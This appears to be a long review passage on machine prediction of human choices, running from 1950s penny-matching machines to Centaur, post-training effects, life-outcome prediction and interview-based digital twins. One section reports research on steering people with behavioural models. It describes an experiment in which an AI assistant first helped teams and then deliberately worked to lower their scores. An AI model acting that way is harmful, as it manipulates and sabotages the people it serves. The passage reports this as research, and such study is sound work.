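| 7 | Won, same, lost | Changed twice | Tails | Tails | Machine |
| 8 | Lost, different, lost | None | Tails (random) | Heads | Subject |
| 9 | Lost, different, won | Repeated twice | Heads | Heads | Machine |
| 10 | Won, same, lost | Changed the last two times | Tails | Tails | Machine |

The machine is right in three of its seven random guesses and all three of its real predictions. Once it had recorded this subject's play twice in every situation that comes up, it would win every play.

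Real people are much less regular. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%, a gain of about six and a half pennies per hundred plays. A machine guessing at random would do this well less than once in a billion attempts, so SEER had certainly found some pattern in people's choices, but its edge on any single play was tiny.

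Colleagues of Hagelbarger and Shannon also connected the two machines through a third, which acted as umpire, and had them play several thousand games. Shannon's machine, the smaller of the two, won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues got a similar result when they simulated both machines in software. Shannon's machine won all ten 200-play games, with an average score of 113 to 87, although SEER led after 50 plays in three of them.

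Hagelbarger credited the smaller machine's "agility", and its rules do seem to let it adapt faster. Suppose an opponent who has always done one thing in some situation starts doing the opposite. A SEER counter at +3 reverses its instruction only after four contrary plays, though SEER starts guessing at random before then. Shannon's machine starts guessing at random after one contrary play and predicts the new behaviour after two. This speed is a big advantage against another machine that keeps adapting, but it may matter less against a person with stable habits, for whom a longer record gives a better estimate.

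### Longer memories and combined models

Both machines use only the last two plays to define a situation, because memory made of relays was expensive. Breazu and colleagues also wrote a predictor without this limit. It takes the most recent play and finds every earlier point in the game where it occurred. Then it does the same for the last two plays, the last three and so on, until it reaches a sequence that has occurred at most once before. It bases its guess on the longest sequence for which the evidence favours one option. Data compression programs use a similar method.

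This predictor beat SEER by an average of 113 to 87 over 200 plays and Shannon's machine by 114 to 86, but it lost some of the games if they stopped at 50 plays. Each play can go four ways for the opponent (same or different, won or lost), so there are 64 possible sequences of three plays and 1,024 of five. Most of the longer sequences never come up twice in 200 plays. The predictor most often used sequences of three plays and never more than five.

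These scores don't measure how well the predictor would do against people. When it looks back at an earlier occurrence, it counts the option that would have won for the opponent, even if the opponent chose the other one. That suits SEER, whose counter works exactly this way. Breazu and colleagues suggest that counting what the opponent did might work better against people, but they haven't tested it. They write that their predictor usually beat the people who tried it, but they give no figures.

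In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran several Markov models with different memory lengths side by side. One used only the player's last move, another the last two, and so on. The program chose each move using the model that had scored best over the last few rounds. It played 300 rounds against each of 52 students at Zhejiang University, who earned money for winning, and it beat more than 95% of them. Against one student it won 198 rounds and lost 47.

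Eleven of the students faced a version with ten models. The researchers also worked out how each model would have scored alone on the same moves. The scores are wins minus losses over 300 rounds, averaged across the eleven students.

| Moves the model uses | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 47.7 |
| 5 | 38.4 |
| 6 | 33.1 |
| 7 | 26.7 |
| 8 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 7.3 |
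| 10 | 20.5 |
| Combined program | 35.6 |

This is the peaking described earlier, where extra inputs first improve accuracy and then reduce it. There are 81 possible sequences of four moves, so 300 rounds can cover each one a few times. But there are 6,561 possible sequences of eight moves, and most of them never appear in 300 rounds.

The combined program did worse than four of its components. The researchers combined the models because different ones worked best for different students, with the best memory length ranging from one move to ten. But some of that variation is luck, since even if both sides played at random, a score over 300 rounds would typically be about 14 points from zero. A program that switches to whichever model did best over the last ten rounds is mostly picking models that were lucky. A fixed memory of four moves might therefore have been better, but we can't be sure,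 because students might have played differently against a different program.

A more cautious way to combine models is to weight all of them by their whole record. Satat, in *Mind Reader*, a student project, does this for 26 simple rules, including versions of Shannon's and Hagelbarger's. The weight of each rule is proportional to

exp(−η × the rule's total error so far)

where η controls how fast the program stops listening to bad rules. With Satat's setting for a game to 50 points, a rule with five more confident wrong guesses than another gets about a sixth of its weight. Researchers judge such methods by their *regret*, which is how much worse the predictor did over the whole sequence than the best fixed rule in its set, judged afterwards. The Zhejiang program had a regret of about 21 points per student, since the best single model for each student would have averaged 57. Low regret is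 only useful if one of the rules is any good, however. Against simulated coin flips, Satat's program was right 50% of the time and didn't settle on any rule.

### Models that include a theory of the player

Tian and colleagues based their program on a theory about how people reason in games. In their version of matching pennies, the program hides a treasure on the left or right and the human player digs on one side. A player who doesn't think ahead digs where the treasure was last time. A player who thinks one step further expects the program to avoid the side they last dug on, so they dig on the other side. At each further level, the player assumes their opponent is one level below them. The choices start repeating after four levels, so there are only four patterns to consider. Tian and colleagues assumed that players switch between levels after wins and losses, and the program estimates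 the probabilities of these switches for each player during the game.

It finished ahead of 27 out of 30 volunteers over 150 rounds. When a version that hid the treasure at random played the same people, the scores stayed close to even. This 90% is the share of people beaten, whereas SEER's 53.3% is the share of rounds won, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Small advantages add up over 150 rounds, and a predictor that was right just 55% of the time against everyone would finish ahead of almost nine people in ten.

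The result is also only weak evidence that people reason in levels. After a win, two of the four patterns lead the player to dig on the same side again and the other two lead them to switch. After a loss, the patterns also split two and two, but into different pairs. The program can't distinguish the patterns within a pair at that point, so it learns how likely this person is to repeat or switch after a win or a loss, which is much the same as what SEER learned without any theory.

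A newer approach uses a program to search for a theory of how people choose. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used 129,087 rock-paper-scissors choices that 411 people had made against various bots. Their system, AlphaEvolve, uses a language model to write small prediction programs, scores them on the data, and then uses the model to improve the highest-scoring ones. The best program predicted people's moves about as well as a recurrent neural network, and clearly better than assigning each move a probability of one third. It also beat a model game theorists had designed by hand.

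The researchers then picked out the simplest program that was almost as accurate as the best. It has three parts:

- a running estimate of how well each move has paid off, given what both players did in the previous round
- a count of the opponent's past moves, used to choose a reply to the move the opponent seems likely to make
- a tendency to repeat one's own last move, whether or not it won

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues present these parts only as hypotheses about how people's minds work. A different program could predict equally well, and this one describes the average player.

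### Which habits are reliable

People do alternate too much, but the tendency is weak. On Kleinberg and colleagues' coin-flipping data, a predictor that always expected a change would do slightly worse than SEER. Other habits depend on the result of the last round. Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016), in *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, found that people were more likely to change their move after a loss or a draw. After a loss, they tended to switch to the move that their last one would have beaten (rock to scissors), and after a draw, to the move that would have beaten their last one (rock to paper).

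But a predictor can't safely assume that people will "stay after a win, shift after a loss". Dyson's participants played a computer that chose at random. When Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, again gave people an opponent they couldn't exploit, the players' behaviour was close to random. In *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a brain-imaging experiment with 46 players, people repeated a winning move only 26% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They repeated their previous move 27% of the time overall, so they seem to have been avoiding repetition in general. This conflicts with the tendency to repeat in Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues' program, though that program describes people facing bots with patterns they could learn.

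A predictor therefore does better to measure the subject's habits during the game than to assume them in advance, and its success also depends on which habits it measures. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) had 192 students each play 300 rounds against one of eight bots. Each bot tracked one kind of pattern, and some patterns required more memory than others. The simplest bots counted only how often the player moved up, moved down or stayed. Most players beat these bots by exploiting their predictions, but the three most complex bots won reliably.

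One of the two most successful bots tracked how a player's next change of move depended on their last change and on whether that change had won. Shannon's machine stores nearly the same information, plus the result of the play before last. Only 4 of the 26 students who faced this bot avoided losing to it. So the 1950s machines tracked the right kind of information, and the regularities people could correct were the more obvious ones.

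In *operant learning* tasks, where people find out by trial and error which option is rewarded, earlier choices affect later ones even after a model accounts for the rewards. Shteingart and Loewenstein (2016), in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, found that these effects were larger and more alike from person to person than those in sequences people tried to make random. They explain the difference by proposing that people who try to be random suppress their normal habits, each in their own way. This suggests that choice history should be a more useful input for subjects who aren't trying to be unpredictable.

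### One person's habits and everyone's

Shteingart and Loewenstein's main data came from 30 people who each wrote a sequence of 1,000 heads and tails that was meant to be random. Their model calculates the probability of heads as

P(heads) = 1 / (1 + e^−Q), where Q = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

x₁ is +1 if the last choice was heads and −1 if it was tails, x₂ is defined the same way for the choice before that, and so on. A negative β₁ means the person tends to alternate, and a positive β₁ means they tend to repeat.

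Suppose one person has a β₁ of −0.5, another has +0.5, and all other coefficients are zero. The first person changes their choice 62% of the time, and the second repeats their previous choice just as often. A predictor that fits a separate model to each person can be right 62% of the time, but one that fits a single model to both is right only half the time because the two habits cancel out.

The real data showed a similar but messier pattern. The average β₁ was close to zero, so the last choice seemed to have almost no effect on the next. But β₁ was clearly different from zero for 20 of the 30 people, positive for some and negative for others. Always predicting a change was no better than guessing. The best model fitted to everyone was right 54% of the time, while separate models for each person were right 61%.

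The 61% is above the ceiling of about 58% for Kleinberg and colleagues' lookup table, which pooled everyone's sequences, though the tasks also differed. The separate models worked best with the last three choices, while the pooled model worked best with the last eight, probably because the older choices helped indicate what kind of person was writing the sequence.

Some rock-paper-scissors players are also much easier to predict than others. For *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025), Arai, Jacob and colleagues recruited volunteers online to play 300 rounds against a small neural network, which predicted each move from the last two moves by each side and updated after every round. The 298 players who seemed to be paying attention lost an average of 15.4 more rounds than they won. Scores varied about twice as much between players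 as luck alone would produce.

Averaged over all players, each response to a win, loss or draw had a probability close to one third, which looks like random play. However, individual players seemed to switch between a few simple rules, such as "play the next move up after a win". They did somewhat better just after a switch, when what the network had learned about them was out of date. A predictor that assumes fixed habits will miss these switches, but one that quickly discards old moves will have too little data to learn each rule. SEER and Shannon's machine differed in how they handled this trade-off.

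### Using a model of someone's choices to steer them

These predictors only guess the next choice, but someone with a good model of how a person responds can also use it to influence what that person does. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan developed a general method for this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They first train a recurrent neural network to predict people's choices in a task. They then train a second program, the adversary, on this network instead of on a person, and it learns by trial and error how to bring about the behaviour its designers want. Finally, they use the adversary on real people.

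Dezfouli and colleagues report that the adversary succeeded in all three tasks they tried: choosing between options for rewards, holding back a response, and making a social decision. In the first task, the adversary set the rewards before each choice, so it could use them to create a target behaviour, whereas SEER could exploit only habits that the subject already had. The adversary's model of the person didn't have to be right about every choice, because the adversary could keep adjusting the rewards as the person responded.

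*Learning to Lie* (2025) compares two models that an attacker might use. In the experiment, an AI assistant helped teams of people for ten rounds, then tried to lower their scores for another fifteen. The assistant planned its attack with a model based on psychological theory for 12 teams and with a model learned from data for 13. Attacks planned with the learned model lowered scores significantly more. Scores under the theory-based attack were also lower than the first ten rounds would have suggested, but with so few teams, that difference could have been due to chance.

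## Predicting from the situation the person faces

Matching pennies offers the same two options with the same payoffs in every round, so SEER and Shannon's machine could learn only from earlier moves. Most choices come with more information. Gambles differ in their prizes and odds, and people in psychology experiments get instructions, new options and feedback. A predictor that uses this information can make an informed guess about even someone's first choice, before there is any history to learn from.

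### Gambles and games

Suppose people can have either £3 for certain or an 80% chance of £4. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, at £3.20, but it may pay nothing. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Erev and colleagues published in 2017, predicts how many people will take the gamble by simulating a crowd. As *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes it, each simulated person gives each option a score, which is the sum of three numbers:

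- an estimate of the option's average payoff
- the average of a few imagined outcomes
- random noise

The imagined outcomes come from four procedures, which correspond to minimising immediate regret, avoiding the worst outcome, maximising the chance of a gain and treating all outcomes as equally likely. The last procedure favours the certain £3, because the average of £4 and nothing is £2. BEAST's forecast is the share of simulated people who choose each option.

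Plonsky and colleagues' BEAST-GB feeds BEAST's forecast into a machine learning system as an extra input. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), BEAST predicted choices between gambles with known odds far better than classical decision theories did. With BEAST as its only behavioural input, the machine learning system predicted the group's choices on these problems as well as averaging the choices of about 17 people would. This number of people is called the system's "equivalent number of observations".

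With much more data, a model may need less theory. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes how Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on about 13,000 gambling problems. The network revealed regularities that none of the 21 existing theories had captured, including that the value people put on an outcome depends on the other outcomes on offer.

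All three models predict group rates. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) explains that researchers aim to predict a probability because it covers both the variation in one person's choices and the differences between people. But predicting individuals requires separating the two. If 70% of choices are for A, everyone might choose A 70% of the time, or 70% of people might always choose A. A model that receives only the gamble is right 70% of the time either way. Information about the person could raise that figure to 100% in the second case but can't raise it in the first.

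The same limit applies to the largest study of one-off games. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu et al., 2024) covers more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games, each with a table of payoffs like the one for matching pennies but with different numbers. The researchers studied initial play, so players had no earlier rounds to learn from. They found that how far people reason ahead depends on the game, which theories with fixed settings can't capture. Their neural network predicts from the payoffs, so it gives the same forecast for everyone in the same position. In matching pennies that forecast would be close to 50%, because the payoffs give no reason to prefer either side.

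### Centaur

Centaur predicts a particular person's next choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They first transcribed 160 psychology experiments into ordinary English to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, starting with the instructions and then listing what the person saw, what they chose and any feedback they got on each trial.

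The researchers then fine-tuned Llama by continuing its training on these transcripts. A language model normally learns to predict every word of a text, but here only the person's responses counted towards the training loss, not the instructions or feedback. The researchers kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

The researchers trained the model on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table gives the log loss, where lower is better. Psychologists had designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task.

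| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A log loss of 0.44 means that Centaur gave the response the person made a probability of about 64%, as a geometric average, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Some experiments had more than two options. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments.

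The cognitive models are easier for Centaur to beat than they look. For the three slot machines, the researchers took the cognitive model's settings from a task with two machines. The model's log loss of 0.98 is only slightly better than the 1.10 from giving each machine a probability of one third. For the familiar experiments, they fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Some cognitive models can still learn from a person's earlier choices. But a theory of gambling with fixed parameters makes the same prediction for everyone, whereas Centaur receives the person's whole session so far.

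Oh and Gobet's results for two sets of gambles suggest how much this extra input can matter. One set is Peterson and colleagues' 13,000 problems, and the other comes from a 2018 prediction competition in which people faced the same problem 25 times.

| Predictor | Log loss, 13,000 problems | Log loss, 2018 competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for each option | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cognitive model | 0.66 | 0.66 |
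| Small language model, not fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Llama 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Centaur | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The small model has 0.6 billion parameters and was not specially trained on human choices, but it predicted the competition data as well as Llama did. It probably predicted that people would repeat what they had just chosen in the same problem, which requires little understanding of gambles. Most of Centaur's lead over the cognitive model in this competition may therefore come from using the person's earlier choices. Centaur's advantage is harder to explain this way on the 13,000 problems, where the small model did only slightly better than the cognitive model.

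Centaur also doesn't beat specialised models on every new task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which isn't in Psych-101. In this test, people must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. A model designed for the test predicted their choices better than Centaur did.

The same paper found that Centaur struggled to produce humanlike behaviour when it had to continue from its own choices instead of a real person's. In one task, some simulated participants never adapted when the better option changed. Binz and colleagues, however, report that Centaur earned about as much as people in their own simulations of the Horizon Task. A model that predicts the next choice well may be much worse at predicting the next ten, because its wrong guesses aren't corrected during a simulation.

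### Chat models predict people worse

The language models most people use have also had additional training, but of a different kind. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Developers then use *post-training* to turn it into a helpful assistant, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or to reason step by step before answering.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (May 2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested how post-training affects predictions of human choices. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted the responses better, as measured by log loss, in almost every direct comparison.

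The differences were small. The average Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that can also process images. But between the Qwen2 and Qwen3.5 generations of Alibaba's models, d rose from 0.02 to 0.16 for instruction-following models, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

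Binz and colleagues suggest that post-trained models predict people less well because post-training replaces common human mistakes with correct answers. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that the gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks. Post-trained models may also be too confident, but overconfidence alone would worsen only the log loss, and accuracy fell too.

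Most studies that use language models to stand in for people use post-trained models, and this choice may cause some of the studies' errors. It probably doesn't cause most of the errors in predicting individuals, because personal details made almost no difference to any model's predictions, including those of base models.

Post-training can also help if it trains the model to predict people. Centaur was post-trained this way, which improved its predictions on the Psych-201 tasks that were new to it by a d of 0.28. But the training has to match the kind of prediction. Oh and Gobet tested Socrates, a set of models trained on 2.9 million survey responses to predict how people with a given demographic profile would answer. On Psych-101, the larger version had an average log loss of 8.65, much worse than the 0.98 it would have scored by giving every option equal probability.

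Oh and Gobet attribute this to the difference between predicting a population's answers and following one person's choices. That may be part of the explanation, but a log loss of 8.65 means that Socrates typically gave the person's actual response a probability of about 0.02%. Guessing evenly among the valid responses would do far better, so Socrates probably assigned most of its probability to a different kind of answer.

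### The shortcut objection

Because Centaur receives a person's earlier choices along with the task, it could ignore the task and predict from the person's habits, such as repeating the last response. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of its advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even without a description of the task, and that it did worse than those models in some other tasks when they removed the choice history.

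Liu and Ding tested Centaur with three altered prompts in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), using the four tasks on which it had performed best. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. Given only the person's responses, it beat them on two. With a false instruction to always answer J, it again beat them on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, though they also report that it did significantly better with the original prompts.

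In some of these tasks, the cognitive model is easy to beat. In one of the four, where people estimate a quantity from several cues, Oh and Gobet list a log loss of 2.20 for chance, 1.92 for the cognitive model and 1.12 for Centaur. Centaur could lose almost three quarters of its advantage over chance and still match the cognitive model. It could therefore be relying heavily on the information that Liu and Ding removed, even though it succeeded with a reduced prompt.

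The false instruction is also a strange test for a predictor. In the transcript, a person is told to press J but keeps pressing other keys, so a predictor should expect them to keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur did not predict J. That may count against the claim that it simulates a person following instructions, but it was the right response for predicting this person.

### Removing the inputs one at a time

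Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut objection on many more experiments. They fine-tuned fourteen models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, and gave eight of them prompts with less and less information. Their test separates four inputs: the instructions, the stimuli (what the person sees on each trial), the feedback and the person's earlier choices.

In one of the experiments, people learn which geometric shapes belong to which of two categories. The full transcript might mention a small white triangle, the category the person chose and the correct answer. The *content-masked* version replaces the instructions with a short statement of the possible responses, replaces the triangle with "a shape" and removes the correct answer from the feedback. It keeps the layout of each trial and the person's choices. The *history-only* version keeps only the short statement and the choices.

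To compare experiments with different numbers of options, Oh and Gobet define retention as

R = (ln k − L_reduced) / (ln k − L_full)

Here k is the number of options, and L_full and L_reduced are the log losses with the full and reduced prompts. A predictor that gives every option the same probability has a log loss of ln k. R is therefore 1 if removing the input doesn't change the log loss, 0 if it brings the model down to chance, and negative if the model then does worse than chance.

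The last column of the table shows what these values would mean in a two-option task where the log loss with the full prompt is 0.44.

| Prompt | Average retention | Log loss in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Content masked | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| History only | −0.26 | 0.76 |

The retention figures are averages over 27 experiments, and their order was the same for all eight models. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5% of the total loss, masking the stimuli and feedback for 75.7%, and removing the layout for 11.7%. Retention fell at every step in 18 of the experiments. Four showed a real reversal, and the other five changed order only between conditions that were already at or below chance.

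Masking the stimuli and feedback would have made no difference if the models had ignored them, so the strongest version of the shortcut objection is wrong for these models on most of the experiments. The result largely agrees with the earlier findings. Removing instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had found, and choice history was enough for good predictions in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, though not on average across all 27.

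The experiment shows which inputs these models use, but not how well someone could predict from each input, because Oh and Gobet didn't retrain the models on the reduced prompts. A model with no information could get a retention of 0 by giving each option the same probability, so a negative value means that the models made confident mistakes on prompts unlike those they had trained on. Earlier choices can be useful by themselves, since Shteingart and Loewenstein's models used only those to predict people's attempts at random sequences. A model trained on history-only prompts might therefore do much better than −0.26.

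For the same reason, the 75.7% figure depends partly on the order in which Oh and Gobet removed the inputs, so it isn't the share of predictable behaviour that depends on stimuli and feedback. Removing the instructions may have had little effect because the remaining trials made the rules of the task obvious. If Oh and Gobet had removed the stimuli and feedback first, the instructions might have mattered more. Training a separate model on each combination of inputs would better measure how well each input can support prediction.

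Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials to check whether the models treat order sensibly. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were independent, so their order should not matter, and shuffling had almost no effect on the fine-tuned models. In another, people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in that experiment. This fits the idea that the models had learned when order is informative, but the shuffled offers formed sequences that the real experiment could never produce, which might have disrupted the models even if they had not learned this. Also, only one of the experiments had independent trials.

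Predicting from a person's habits is a problem mainly when the situation changes, for example when someone's usual slot machine stops paying. A predictor that also uses the feedback the person receives can predict that they will switch.

Researchers also disagree about whether prediction explains anything. Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) replies that Centaur contains no account of the mental processes behind a choice and could learn to match behaviour that no human would show. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026) adds that Centaur performs only one task, continuing a story about an experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with no fine-tuning on a well-known learning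 task could fit people's behaviour about as well as Centaur if they had a description of the task. Systems that work very differently can thus make similar predictions. But an accurate predictor can help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory missed, then used them to improve the theory until it fitted as well as Centaur.

### Familiar and unfamiliar experiments

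Centaur's size mattered little for predicting new people's choices in experiments from its training data. Oh and Gobet's models could match it with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many, if they had enough trainable capacity. Results differed for 18 experiments from Psych-201 that weren't in the training data. The table shows how much of the chance-level log loss each model removed, averaged over the experiments where chance is well defined, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

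| Model | Familiar experiments | Unfamiliar experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters, not fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion, fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 14 billion, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Centaur, 70 billion | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model did much better than a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned on the experiments it was trained on, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning still improved the small model on both. The small model seems to have learned how people behave in its training experiments, but to lack the broader knowledge needed to apply this elsewhere.

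Four of the unfamiliar experiments involved learning which options give the highest rewards, as many in Psych-101 do, and the eight main models all scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on them. On seven experiments that were more varied, mostly about language and attention, the models' scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.49. An average over "new tasks" can therefore hide a large difference between performance on new versions of known tasks and performance on new kinds of task.

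Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate the noise ceiling, but only for familiar experiments. Models of very different sizes score almost the same on those experiments, either because they have all reached the ceiling or, as Oh and Gobet acknowledge, because their shared training method causes them to miss the same patterns.

Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same person across experiments. A model can learn someone's habits early in a session and use them to predict later choices in that session, but these datasets can't show whether the habits would help predict the same person's choices in a different situation.

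## Predicting from who the person is

A shop predicting whether a customer will buy a new product has no earlier choices about that product to learn from, but it may know the customer's age, income and answers to old surveys. Researchers have tested how much such background information helps, from a few demographic facts to a two-hour interview. It helps a lot when closely related to the question and very little otherwise, but common measures of accuracy tend not to show this difference.

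### Life outcomes as a hard case

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a child born around 2000. The teams used data from a study that had surveyed the families repeatedly from the child's birth to age 9. The outcomes, measured at age 15, were the child's grades and perseverance, and whether the family had suffered hardship, eviction or a layoff or had taken part in job training. For the grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and 2,121 children with known grades to train on. The organisers then scored the predictions on other children.

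The score was R², which compares a model with a baseline that predicts the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

The best R² was 0.19 for grades, about 0.2 for hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.19 lowers the typical error by only 10%, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9. A simple benchmark model with four inputs did almost as well as the best entries.

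*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² for yes-or-no outcomes also depends on how common the outcome is, which makes the scores hard to compare. About 21% of the training families had experienced a layoff. With an R² of 0.05, well-calibrated forecasts would typically differ from 21% by about 9 percentage points. The best guess for nearly every family would still be "no layoff", so the accuracy would be about the same as the baseline's.

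The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the team's method, which suggests that the errors came mostly from missing information rather than poor models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all the teams learned from the same small set of families.

Other life outcomes have proved easier to predict. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) presents life2vec, a model built from Danish national registers that record events such as diagnoses, new jobs and house moves by the day. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. In a test group of people aged 35 to 65, its predictions of whether each person would die within four years were right nearly four times in five. Half of the group had died, so a constant guess would have been right half the time. In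 the general population, few people of that age die within four years, so always predicting survival would be far more accurate than life2vec was in the test. The model can distinguish people at high risk from people at low risk, but most of the people it marks as high-risk in the general population would survive.

*Large language models predict cognition and education* also reports that language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did.

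None of these outcomes is a single choice by the person, as calling heads or tails is. Landlords decide on evictions, employers decide on layoffs, and people don't choose most illnesses. Even a teenager's grades depend on teachers, parents and luck as well as on thousands of small decisions. So neither the Challenge's low scores nor life2vec's success shows how predictable choices are. But the Challenge illustrates well what goes wrong when a predictor has a lot of data about someone and still predicts incorrectly.

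### Why the predictions missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted, and they didn't tell the main interviewer which children these were. They divide the prediction error into two parts:

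expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. It is the error that remains at the noise ceiling. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people.

The interviews turned up three sources of irreducible error. One was that some important events happened after the last input. A girl the researchers call Bella was happy at 9, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and she started to struggle at school. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and spent that one term in the basement, often playing video games, until his mother made him work upstairs again.

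The survey also missed things it could have measured. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning during a difficult period. Some of the survey's measurements were too coarse. When asked how close she felt to her mother, a girl called Hennessey chose the lowest option, "not very close". Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house, but the model could not distinguish her from every other child who had picked that option.

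These stories don't show how much each source contributed. A family asked about a bad year at school can usually think of a reason, and other children may have had similar troubles without their grades suffering. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, and the missing information seems to have differed from child to child.

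Asking about everything would reduce the irreducible error but increase the learning error. Even if each of the 12,942 inputs had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Nearly every child in the data therefore has a unique combination of inputs, and the model must estimate which differences matter.

Predicting choices is easier in one respect. If someone fills in a survey on Monday and chooses on Tuesday, an event such as a death in the family or a move is unlikely to change their circumstances in between. Language models may also need fewer training cases, because they have already learned from text how facts about people tend to go together. Digital twins, the personalised language models introduced earlier, are an attempt to use both advantages.

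### Twins built from interviews and surveys

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI system interviewed each person by voice for about two hours, covering their life story and views on society. Participants also filled in surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers put each person's material into the prompt of a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study, and asked it to answer as that person would. They withheld each question they were testing and removed questions that overlapped closely with the interview.

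The table gives the accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's own short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
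| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins here reach 92% of test-retest consistency, but always guessing the most common answer would reach 75%. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the retest figure the model closed. It closed two thirds of the gap with the interview and survey together, and about a twentieth with demographics.

The interviews helped partly because they contained some of the answers. The researchers estimate that the transcripts contain the answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Much of the two-hour interview was unnecessary, since a random fifth of the transcript still gave 67.1% accuracy. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers reached 72.6%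 without a language model, using only demographics and survey answers as inputs.

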